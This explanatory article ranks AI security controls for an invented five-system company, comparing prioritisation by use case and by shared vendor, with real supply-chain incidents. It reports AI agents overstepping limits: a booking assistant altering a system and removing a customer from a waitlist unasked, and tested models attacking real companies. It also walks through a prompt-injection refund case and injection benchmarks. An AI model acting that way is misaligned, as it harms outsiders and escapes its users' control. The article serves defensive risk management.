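# Ranking AI security controls by risk across use cases, vendors and agents

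## What is being ranked and why an order is needed

AI security is the branch of computer security that aims to stop people from reading, altering, disrupting or using AI systems, and the data in them, without permission. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide to the subject, also counts it as tampering when someone manipulates a model into behaviour its owner does not want. Organisations protect their systems with controls, which are measures that make a security failure less likely or less harmful. Examples include narrower permissions, a log of what a system did, and a rule that a person must approve a payment before it goes out.

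Controls take money and staff time, and many organisations now run more AI systems than their security staff can examine closely, so they have to decide what comes first. *AI risk management needs a better model*, by the consulting firm BCG, describes companies that have gone from a handful of AI models to hundreds of systems and tools, with product teams and individual employees adding more. BCG argues that when such a company gives every system the same review, harmless requests use up the attention that dangerous ones need, and impatient teams start bypassing the process.

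NIST, the US standards agency, treats that decision as a normal step in managing risk. In the cycle described in its *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), an organisation identifies its risks, estimates how likely and how damaging each is, ranks them, and only then chooses its responses. A companion volume, *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), ties the ranking to the effect each risk could have on the organisation's objectives. This leaves open exactly what should be ranked.

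### Five systems in an invented company

A hypothetical company trains no models of its own and buys from two vendors. A vendor is any outside company that supplies a model, or a product or component built on one. The company runs five systems, each with its own use case. A use case is the job a system does.

| System | Use case | Tool access | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ranks job applicants | None | X |
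| B | Support agent that handles customer email | Reads customer email, issues refunds | X |
| C | Coding agent for 300 developers | Shell and code repositories | Y |
| D | Chat assistant for 5,000 staff | Searches company documents | X |
| E | Summarises public news | None | Y |

B and C are agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or changing records. An agent's tool access is the set of outside systems it can read from or change, along with its permissions in them. C has wide access, including to a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, and a repository, where a team keeps its code.

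### What can go wrong

Buying a model moves only some of the security work to the vendor. The vendor of a hosted model runs the model and the machines beneath it, but according to the OWASP AI Exchange, the customer still has to secure the application around the model, the prompts, the data the system retrieves, the accounts and tool permissions, the handling of output, and the monitoring. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, points out that most organisations use someone else's model because training a large one is so expensive, and that they have little or no means of judging the risk of running it. Where the customer cannot apply a control itself, OWASP advises making it a requirement on the vendor and then checking the vendor's evidence.

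The simplest failure is a data leak, which can happen without an attack. Suppose the filter on D's document search doesn't check users' permissions. A junior employee asks about salaries, and D summarises a file that she has no right to open. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes this kind of leak, caused by a badly configured filter.

Prompt injection requires an attacker, who hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system serves the attacker. Some definitions also include a user who types the hostile instructions directly. The attack works because a language model receives the company's instructions, the user's question, and any email or web page the software has fetched as text. Engineers may intend an email only as data, but its wording can still steer the model.

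Suppose a customer emails system B about a late parcel and adds a sentence telling the assistant that the order qualifies for a full refund. The software copies the whole email into the model's input. If the model follows the sentence, B issues the refund from its own account, with permissions the company gave it, and the log shows an ordinary refund. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because a customer who has no power to issue refunds has used B's power to do so.

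Prompt injection can also affect a system with no tools. An applicant could hide a line of praise in a CV to rise in A's ranking, and a planted sentence on a news page could distort one of E's summaries. What an attacker can gain varies by system. The OWASP AI Exchange lists three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data through an agent: text under the attacker's control reaches the model, the model or a connected agent can read sensitive data, and one of them can send data out. E does not meet the second condition because it handles only public news. Filters and better-trained models stop some injections, but the guide advises organisations to assume that others will get through and to limit in advance what a hijacked system can do.

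Stolen credentials let an attacker bypass the model. Agents log in to other services with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that attackers can steal these when an organisation leaves them unchanged, shares them among several agents or protects them badly. Whoever holds the key can act under the agent's name, and monitoring tuned to the agent's normal behaviour may be slow to detect this. In the invented company, C looks exposed to this risk if each of its 300 developers keeps a working key on a laptop.

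A compromised supplier is harder for the customer to see. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case very close to system B. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and connects a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing what that component may do. The organisation grants broad access when the system starts up and never checks it again. An attacker then takes over the component, uses the old authorisations to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Each step depends on an unreviewed component, a permission checked only once, or poor separation between agents, all weaknesses that an organisation could look for in its own systems.

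In the last failure, an AI assistant booking gym classes altered an Australian booking system in August 2026 to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not undo the removal (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, 2026). No attacker or faulty filter was involved, so whether this counts as a security failure depends partly on the definition. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses "SI" for super intelligence, the agency's current term for such systems, defines incidents to include attacks as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. This wide definition suits an organisation deciding what to protect, because losing a place on a waiting list harms a customer whether or not a hacker caused it.

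### Systems, threats and controls

"Which AI risk should come first?" can be a question about systems, threats or controls. People switch between these without noticing, and the answers can differ.

Inherent risk is the risk of a system before anyone applies controls to it, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. NIST also distinguishes the residual risk an organisation has from the amount it is willing to accept, and the first should not exceed the second. Without controls, B might issue refunds of any size to anybody. With a $50 cap and a person checking unusual cases, its residual risk is much smaller. The phrase "our riskiest system" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of risk is meant. If the company has put controls on B but none on D, B may have the highest inherent risk while D has the highest residual risk.

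Expected loss turns risk into a number. It is the probability of a failure in a given period multiplied by its cost:

expected loss = probability × cost

A failure with a 2% chance of happening this year and a cost of $1 million has an expected loss of $20,000 for the year. NIST also multiplies likelihood by impact, and calls the result exposure. Organisations seldom know either figure well, and many use scores instead, though the reliability of those scores is disputed.

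Suppose the company has estimated its expected losses for two systems and three threats. The amounts are invented and leave out all other risks.

| Expected loss per year | Prompt injection | Faulty document filter | Stolen credentials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (support agent) | $90,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| D (document search) | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |

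The company ranks systems by their row totals, which puts B first, and threats by their column totals, which puts prompt injection first. These two rankings don't establish that the company should first buy a defence against prompt injection for B.

A control for a lower-ranked risk can be the better buy. The company has to compare how much each control lowers the figures in the table with what it costs. Suppose human approval of every refund would remove $60,000 of B's loss from prompt injection and cost $45,000 a year in staff time, while repairing D's document filter would remove $45,000 of loss and cost $5,000. Approval removes more risk, but its net value is $15,000 a year, compared with $40,000 for the repair. The repair is therefore the better buy, even though it protects the lower-ranked system from the lower-ranked threat.

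Ranking controls is harder than this example suggests, for two reasons. First, one control can lower many figures at once. Kressel and colleagues describe "organizational common controls", a baseline that many systems share, and the value of such a control is the sum of its effects on all of them. Second, controls overlap, so the value of one depends on which others are already in place. If the company first caps B's refunds at $50, much of the loss from prompt injection disappears, and human approval has less left to remove.

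Published guidance mostly treats threats and controls separately, and *SAFE-AI* lists them in different tables. A draft that NIST released for comment in November 2026 classifies attacks on AI systems by criteria that include the stage of a system's life at which they occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to mitigate them. A catalogue like that helps a security team avoid overlooking a threat, but the invented company can't use it to decide whether to start with B or D, because that depends on what B may refund and what is in the documents that D can search.

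Most organisations sort systems into risk tiers rather than ranking each one individually. Systems in the same tier receive the same level of review and control. BCG proposes four tiers, ranging from "self-service", where teams follow standard safeguards and proceed without waiting for approval, to prohibited uses. Tiers save work, but when a tier holds more systems than staff can handle, they still have to decide which come first.

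The ranking depends on an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, which lists the owner, vendor, data and permissions of each. A system missing from the inventory is left out of the ranking, however dangerous it is, and finding such systems is a separate task. NIST says more generally that an organisation with incomplete information about its technology cannot fully quantify the impact of its risks.

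Coverage measures how far the work has progressed. It can mean the share of AI systems, or of their activity, that is on the inventory, in the logs or under a particular control. If the invented company logs only D, its logging covers one system in five. But because 5,000 staff use D, those logs might hold most of the company's AI activity. Two managers could therefore report 20% and 70% coverage for the same company on the same day, if one counts systems and the other counts activity.

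This company could begin in four ways. It could start with the uses where a failure would do the most harm to the people and the business affected. It could start with the vendors that many systems share, since a single fault at vendor X could affect A, B and D together. It could start with the agents that can act on outside systems, because they can turn a bad instruction directly into a payment, a deletion or a change to code. Or it could put basic controls on every system before ranking any of them, because an organisation can fix obvious weaknesses without first working out which system is worst.

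## The case for starting with the uses that can do most harm

In the invented company, vendor X's model ranks job applicants in system A, pays refunds in B and answers staff questions in D. A ranking of models would rank all three systems equally. People who would start with the most harmful uses say the job matters more than the model, because a failure of the same model can be trivial in one job and dangerous in another. They would put the most effort where a failure would do the most harm. BCG compares this to the way electric utilities handle power cuts, giving the most serious and widespread ones the most attention.

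The approach also avoids estimating the probability in expected loss, which is hard for a company that has seen few attacks on its AI systems. Such a company usually knows more about the consequences, because it can work out from a description of the job who would suffer if the system gave a wrong answer or leaked its data. But ranking by consequence alone ignores probability, and a modest failure that happens every week can do more harm than a grave one that never happens.

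### From a request to a tier

A tiering procedure begins with a form. In BCG's version, the team that wants to use AI answers a few questions, each tied to a particular risk. For system A, the form might ask whether the output affects anyone's job, credit or health, what personal data the system reads, and whether a person checks the ranking before the company rejects anybody. An automated process then assigns the request to one of four tiers, based on how large the impact would be if things went wrong, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards.

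| Tier | What belongs there | Review | BCG's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Common uses with low inherent risk | No approval needed; the team follows standard practice and the company records the system in its inventory. Takes hours | An assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails |
| Trust but verify | Higher but familiar risks with proven safeguards | A quick check of what differs from earlier cases. Takes days | An approved customer-service chatbot, extended to a new product line |
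| Strategic review | High risks, or risks new to the company | Technical, business, legal and security specialists test the system and decide on safeguards | An assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans |
| Prohibited | Risks the company will not accept | None; company policy usually rules these uses out in advance | An agent that changes customer accounts or starts transactions without human approval, using a new model and outside data |

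System A would go to strategic review. Someone can miss out on a job because of a bad ranking, and if the company has never used AI in hiring, it has no experience or tested safeguards to draw on. System E, the news summariser, would pass through self-service in an afternoon.

BCG suggests that self-service could handle at least 75% of requests, trust but verify up to 20%, and strategic review between 5% and 15%. These are estimates of what a company might expect, and BCG, which sells advice on managing AI risk, gives no data from companies that have tried the scheme. If the estimates are roughly right, specialists would have much less work, because they would examine perhaps one request in ten.

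The tiers only partly rank systems by danger, though, because two of the three grounds, novelty and readiness, concern how much fresh scrutiny a request needs. BCG expects strategic review to shrink as companies build up proven safeguards and more requests qualify for the quicker check. A lending assistant that drops a tier this way still influences who gets a loan, so a failure would do as much harm as before. A security team that used the tiers to decide what to protect first would nevertheless move it down the queue. The company can avoid this by recording the answer about impact separately in the inventory.

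### How public rules draw the line

BCG tells companies to settle who decides but doesn't say who should. US federal agencies have more detailed instructions in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), also known as M-25-21. Under its single threshold, AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on someone's access to housing, credit or employment, on health, and on critical infrastructure.

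OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, so that agencies do not have to argue every case from scratch. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding eligibility for benefits, and screening candidates for federal jobs. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision at any time.

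For a high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment;
- monitor the system for harm and declining performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

A reviewer inside the agency, who took no part in developing the system, examines the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. OMB wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and preferably responsible for the results the system is meant to deliver. That official knows the work but has a reason to want the system running, which makes the independent review important. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would raise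 the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and cannot delegate the task. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. Otherwise, an agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI.

An agency has to reassess an approved system periodically and after any "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change to the system or its context that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

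Other governments also start with the use. *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* (Kaganovich and Chuvakin, 2026), a guide from Google Cloud's security office, lists the four classes in the European Union's AI Act as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as high-risk, so A would normally count as high-risk in Europe too. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

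Singapore leaves more of the sorting of AI uses by risk to financial institutions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) describes a principles-based approach in which each institution works out how to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. Fintech News Singapore reported that an earlier draft tied the strength of controls to how serious an institution judged its AI risks to be. Under that draft, a bank would in effect have to build its own risk tiers.

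The MAS timetable puts management before technical controls. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline of the policy, lists October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk-management systems, and October 2028 for life-cycle controls and staff capability. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. The Singapore guidelines and the EU's high-risk duties have yet to take effect, so the American inventory is the best available record of how a use-based threshold works in practice.

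### What the federal inventory shows

Federal agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year, though the combined figures exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 uses in 2025, up 69% from 2024. Agencies labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. In 2024 they flagged 351 uses (16.5%) under the Biden administration's test, which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome.

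A threshold like this shortens the list but does not rank the uses that remain, and there can still be many of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone reported 215 high-impact uses, according to GovExec (2026), including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. Mistakes by these two tools could have very different consequences, but both are labelled high-impact. The department would need a further test to decide which of the 215 to secure first.

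The label also brings work, which gives agencies a reason to avoid it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had kept 175 of the previously flagged ones in the new category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. The government technology news site FedScoop reports in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that agencies had decided another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's categories presumed they were. Some agencies removed high-impact labels around the time the minimum practices became compulsory in April 2026.

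Some of these changes may be honest corrections, since agencies had been learning a new definition and eight uses moved the other way. But the wording is open to dispute. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI system is a principal basis for a decision, because such systems often inform a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision. That test would cover more systems, including more that don't need close review.

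Classifying a use as high-impact is only useful if controls follow. Brookings found that the inventory lacked some of the required risk-management information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. Agencies may have run tests that they never reported, but a security team choosing what to protect next needs to know which controls exist, and for most of these systems it could not find that in the inventory.

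### Harm to people and value to an attacker

A more basic problem for AI security is that these categories measure harm to people's rights and safety, while an attacker may want something else. By OMB's reasoning, A belongs near the top because hiring is on the list, but the most obvious gain from manipulating A is a better place in the queue for one job. C writes software, which isn't on the list unless the software controls something dangerous. Most criminals would still choose C, because taking it over could let them run commands on the company's computers and alter its code.

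OMB did not write its list to rank systems for security. Its account of AI risk expressly excludes the security and confidentiality of the data that agencies use to train models or feed into them, and agencies authorise the security of their information systems through a separate process. The two concerns overlap, because a significant effect on sensitive or classified government information can make a use high-impact, and OMB counts deliberate manipulation of an AI system as a source of risk. But nobody has measured how much they overlap, and a company that used the list to rank its own systems for security would be relying on that overlap.

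Part of the disagreement is about whose losses count. If A wrongly rejects a good applicant, she suffers most of the harm, and the company may never hear about it. A ranking based on the company's own expected loss could put A well below B. Defenders of the use-based view can answer that the categories exist because a company left to count its own losses will neglect harm to everyone else. That is a fair reason for putting A high on a list of systems to test for accuracy and bias, but a weaker one for assigning the next security engineer to A, unless the harm is likely to come from an attack.

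Supporters can also add security questions to the form. Kaganovich and Chuvakin would have a company ask:

- how far the system can act without human approval;
- whether it follows a fixed path or chooses its own steps towards a goal;
- what data it can reach;
- whether a failure would affect customers, employees or only internal machinery.

If C can change live software without approval, the answer to the first question is enough to make it critical. The answer about data shows how much an attacker could reach by hijacking the agent.

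These questions fix the most obvious mistake, but the guide gives no rule for combining the answers. C is critical for its autonomy but only moderate for its audience, because Kaganovich and Chuvakin place internal coding assistants in the middle group. They also put automated HR screening there, although OMB presumes that screening job candidates is high-impact. They reasonably describe the groups as illustrations that each organisation should adapt, but this means two careful companies could use the same guide and put A in different groups. Questions about autonomy and data access also concern what a system can do rather than what it is for, so giving them more weight brings this view closer to the case for starting with agents.

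The schemes also differ on human approval. Kaganovich and Chuvakin lower a system's rating to moderate when a person must approve each action, whereas OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB's position looks safer for a busy office. Kaganovich and Chuvakin themselves warn that a system is effectively autonomous if its reviewer lacks the time or skill to assess the output and just clicks "OK". A company that lowers a system's rating because of human approval should at least check how often reviewers reject an action.

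### Assistants without a single use

D is hard to place because it has no single use. One employee asks it to shorten meeting minutes, and another pastes in six CVs and asks whom to interview. The second employee has turned D into a hiring tool without filling in a form. The same thing could happen across the US government. FedScoop quotes an OMB official as saying that more than three quarters of large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

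The company could classify D by the most harmful thing staff might do with it, but that would put almost every general assistant in the top tier and defeat the purpose of having tiers. It could instead classify D as an everyday office tool and ban consequential uses such as hiring. OMB leans towards rules of this kind, asking agencies for a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, along with safeguards and oversight. Kaganovich and Chuvakin call rules that exist only on paper "governance theater" and argue that a control should count towards lowering a system's risk only if software can verify it.

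For D, that would mean blocking the assistant from HR files and perhaps detecting batches of CVs in what staff upload. These measures would stop some of the misuse, but an employee could still type in the details, and the faulty document filter behind the earlier salary leak would remain. A security team may learn more from which documents a general assistant can open than from any description of its use.

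### Tiers that go out of date

A tier can also become wrong after approval. Suppose B began by drafting replies for staff to send, and the company placed it in the "trust but verify" tier. Six months later, someone connects it to the refund system. The inventory still describes a drafting tool, but B now pays out money based on emails from strangers, which resembles BCG's example of a prohibited use.

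OMB's rule on significant modifications should cover this, since giving B the power to pay refunds plainly changes its impact. Smaller changes are harder to catch. BCG's example for "trust but verify" is a chatbot that gains a new product line and a small extra capability, with a quick review of the updated context. A quick review is sensible for one such extension, but after five the system may be very different from the one the specialists tested, even though no single change looked significant.

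Triggering reviews automatically would be more dependable than asking the system's owner whether a change matters. The company could require a new form whenever B gains a tool, a data source or a new group of users, and set its permissions software to block the change until the form is submitted. This would cause some unnecessary reviews. It would also miss changes the vendor makes, such as a new version of the model, unless the contract required the vendor to announce them.

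On this view, A comes first because a failure can deprive someone of a job, and B comes second because it handles customers' money and correspondence. D is third because company documents contain private information. C is fourth because its mistakes reach the public mainly through the software it helps write, and E is last. C would rank much higher if that software ran medical equipment or anything else that could injure someone.

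## The case for starting with suppliers that many systems share

A ranking by use puts A, B and D in three different places, although all three run on a model from vendor X. People who would start with suppliers think this ranking hides the company's biggest weakness. A breach at X could expose applicants' CVs, customers' email and internal documents at once, and one control on the connection to X might protect all of them. They would therefore rank the parts that systems share before the systems themselves.

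A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or breach disrupts several systems at once because they share a component. Engineers worry about such failures because the same fault can disable both a system and its backup.

### The arithmetic of a shared vendor

Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and a compromise costs the company $1 million for every system that depends on that supplier. If A, B and D had three separate suppliers, the expected loss would be $20,000 per system, or $60,000 in total. If all three depend on X, one compromise costs $3 million, so the total expected loss is still $60,000.

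What changes is how the losses fall:

| Systems lost in a year | Three independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 98% |
| One | 5.76% | 0% |
| Two | 0.12% | 0% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 2% |

Sharing a supplier makes a year without any loss more likely, but it also raises the chance of losing all three systems from 8 in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02) to 2%, which is 2,500 times as high. This matters a great deal to a company that could survive a $1 million loss but not a $3 million one, even though its expected loss is the same either way.

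A control is also worth more when systems share a supplier. Suppose a control that halves a supplier's risk costs $12,000 a year. Applying it to X lowers the expected loss by $30,000, a net gain of $18,000. If the systems used three separate suppliers, the company would have to buy the control three times, spending $36,000 to save the same $30,000.

A ranking by expected loss per system doesn't show this, because A, B and D each have an expected loss of $20,000 whether or not they share a supplier. A manager who considers A alone sees a $12,000 control that saves $10,000 and turns it down, then does the same for B and D. The manager would see that the control is worth buying only by adding up its savings across all three systems.

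The example also assumes that a compromise at X always reaches every system. A more realistic version is:

expected loss = chance of a compromise × the sum, over all systems, of (chance that it reaches the system × cost if it does)

The vendor largely determines the chance of a compromise, but the customer can often lower the chance that a compromise reaches a system. If the second chance fell from 100% to 50% for each of A, B and D, the company would save $30,000 a year, even if security at X did not improve.

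### What the systems share

Systems can share model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. If A, B and D run on the same weights, a hidden instruction that steers one may well steer the others, so an attacker could reuse it. The attacker would still have to get the instruction into each system, and A cannot issue refunds even if it is steered.

Sharing a hosting account or a connector is more dangerous in that respect. A connector links an AI product to another service, such as a customer database, and usually logs in with a token. An attacker who steals a vendor's stored tokens can enter many customers' accounts without manipulating a model.

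Developers also use the same software packages in different programs. An attacker who adds malicious code to a new version of a package can reach everyone who installs that version, whichever model they use. B and C have different model vendors, but a compromised package that both use could make them fail at the same time.

### Whether different models fail together

When systems share weights, moving one of them to another company's model can help, but it helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

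Early work on this problem was mostly theoretical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when competing firms use the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate case by case and nothing unexpected goes wrong. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 of how often systems built from shared components exclude the same people.

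In a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models from the same company agreed more often, but after allowing for accuracy the difference was only about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. Accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies, so a customer who switches from one leading model to another may keep many of the same mistakes.

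Copies of a single model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran the same model, across four model families. For N agents with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. In the experiment, ten agents forecasting together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, at 70.2%. By the same formula, two copies are worth about 1.2 independent agents. A company that asks a second copy of X's model to check B's refunds would get little extra protection.

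*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, so the figures may not hold for new questions. Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such result depends on what a researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions are compared. For example, if one wrong option looks especially plausible, even unrelated models will agree on it more than a third of the time.

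Getting an exam question wrong is also different from obeying an attacker. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks directly in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They built agents on six models and ran them on copies of popular websites, with hostile instructions planted in text that an ordinary user could edit, such as the location of a calendar event. They tested each model on 630 combinations of task and attack, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

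Of the attacks that beat GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, an average of 82.5% also beat the other models. About 27% of all attacks beat those models, so attacks that beat GPT-5 were roughly three times as likely to succeed against them. Attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant, transferred 39.1% of the time. Part of the gap arises because more than three times as many attacks beat DeepSeek-R1 as beat GPT-5, so most of the attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1 could not also have beaten GPT-5.

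A much larger test provides similar evidence, with limits. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine companies. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and on several model families. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer. The organisers also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen but transferred to none of the closed models.

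Both experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. The results still suggest that moving B to another vendor would stop some prompt injections but let many others through. The move would protect much better against theft of X's tokens, because the thief would also have to break into a second company.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to visitors on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their sales and support records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another without a password.

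Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, said that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later entered Drift's cloud environment, where they took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators found that the attackers had also opened a very small number of email accounts through Drift, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

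These customers had the same supplier and the same attacker, but their losses varied widely. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had the text of its support cases stolen in just over three minutes on 17 August and learned of the breach six days later (Cloudflare, 2025). Some of its customers had pasted secrets into their support requests. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The software company Elastic found that the breach had exposed one email account and left its Salesforce data untouched.

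The attackers also tried a stolen token on Okta, an identity-management company, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes the failure to a rule that accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved internet addresses. The same rule would probably have stopped the Salesforce thefts elsewhere, but Okta notes that many software vendors do not offer it.

No AI model made a mistake in this attack. A ranking based on use could easily have placed a sales chatbot near the bottom, even though it held a key to the customer database.

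### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program call models from many vendors in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry from which developers install Python packages. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* what they believe happened. LiteLLM's release process used a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version, and at some point it fetched a compromised copy. The scanner ran in the same environment as the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the attackers could take those credentials and publish their own versions. A breach at one of LiteLLM's suppliers therefore harmed LiteLLM's customers.

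The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer period looks more plausible, because LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes. There would be fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

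One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. Mercor told The Record that it was one of thousands of firms affected (*Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It is less certain how the attackers got into Mercor, because the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relays a report that they first used a compromised VPN credential.

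Many of the installations that stayed safe used a simple control called pinning, which tells the installer to use one exact version of a package. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the software) pins its components, and customers who used it were not affected. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore versions released too recently, such as within the last three days. A cooldown of that length would have blocked both malicious versions, since PyPI removed them within hours. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to exempt those.

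Some companies at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or another tool installed it. An inventory that lists only contracted vendors would have omitted it.

### One test vendor and several AI developers

Irregular tests new models' hacking skills on behalf of AI developers. In one of its exercises, a model had to break into an invented company on a simulated network. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were told in the instructions that they had no internet access. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the invented company shared its name with a real website, which some models then attacked.

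Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In four of the six, the model attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target. A Meta spokesperson blamed a similar attack on a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) links all three developers to the same vendor.

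The name clash harmed outsiders. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that it affected several customers, and says there is no evidence that anyone breached those customers' own systems.

Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. One proper check of the environment would have protected every developer that used it. Sharing a vendor also helped the warning spread, which might not have happened if each developer had used its own. Anthropic found the problem in its own records and told the vendor, Irregular, on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

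### How organisations rank their vendors

The usual starting point is a register of suppliers, which turns the inventory around by listing what depends on each supplier. Suppose that developers at the invented company built B and C with the same open-source package:

| Shared part | Systems | What a breach could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor X | A, B, D | CVs, customer email, refunds, company documents |
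| Vendor Y | C, E | Code, developers' computers, news summaries |
| Open-source package | B, C | Any credentials on the machines that run it |

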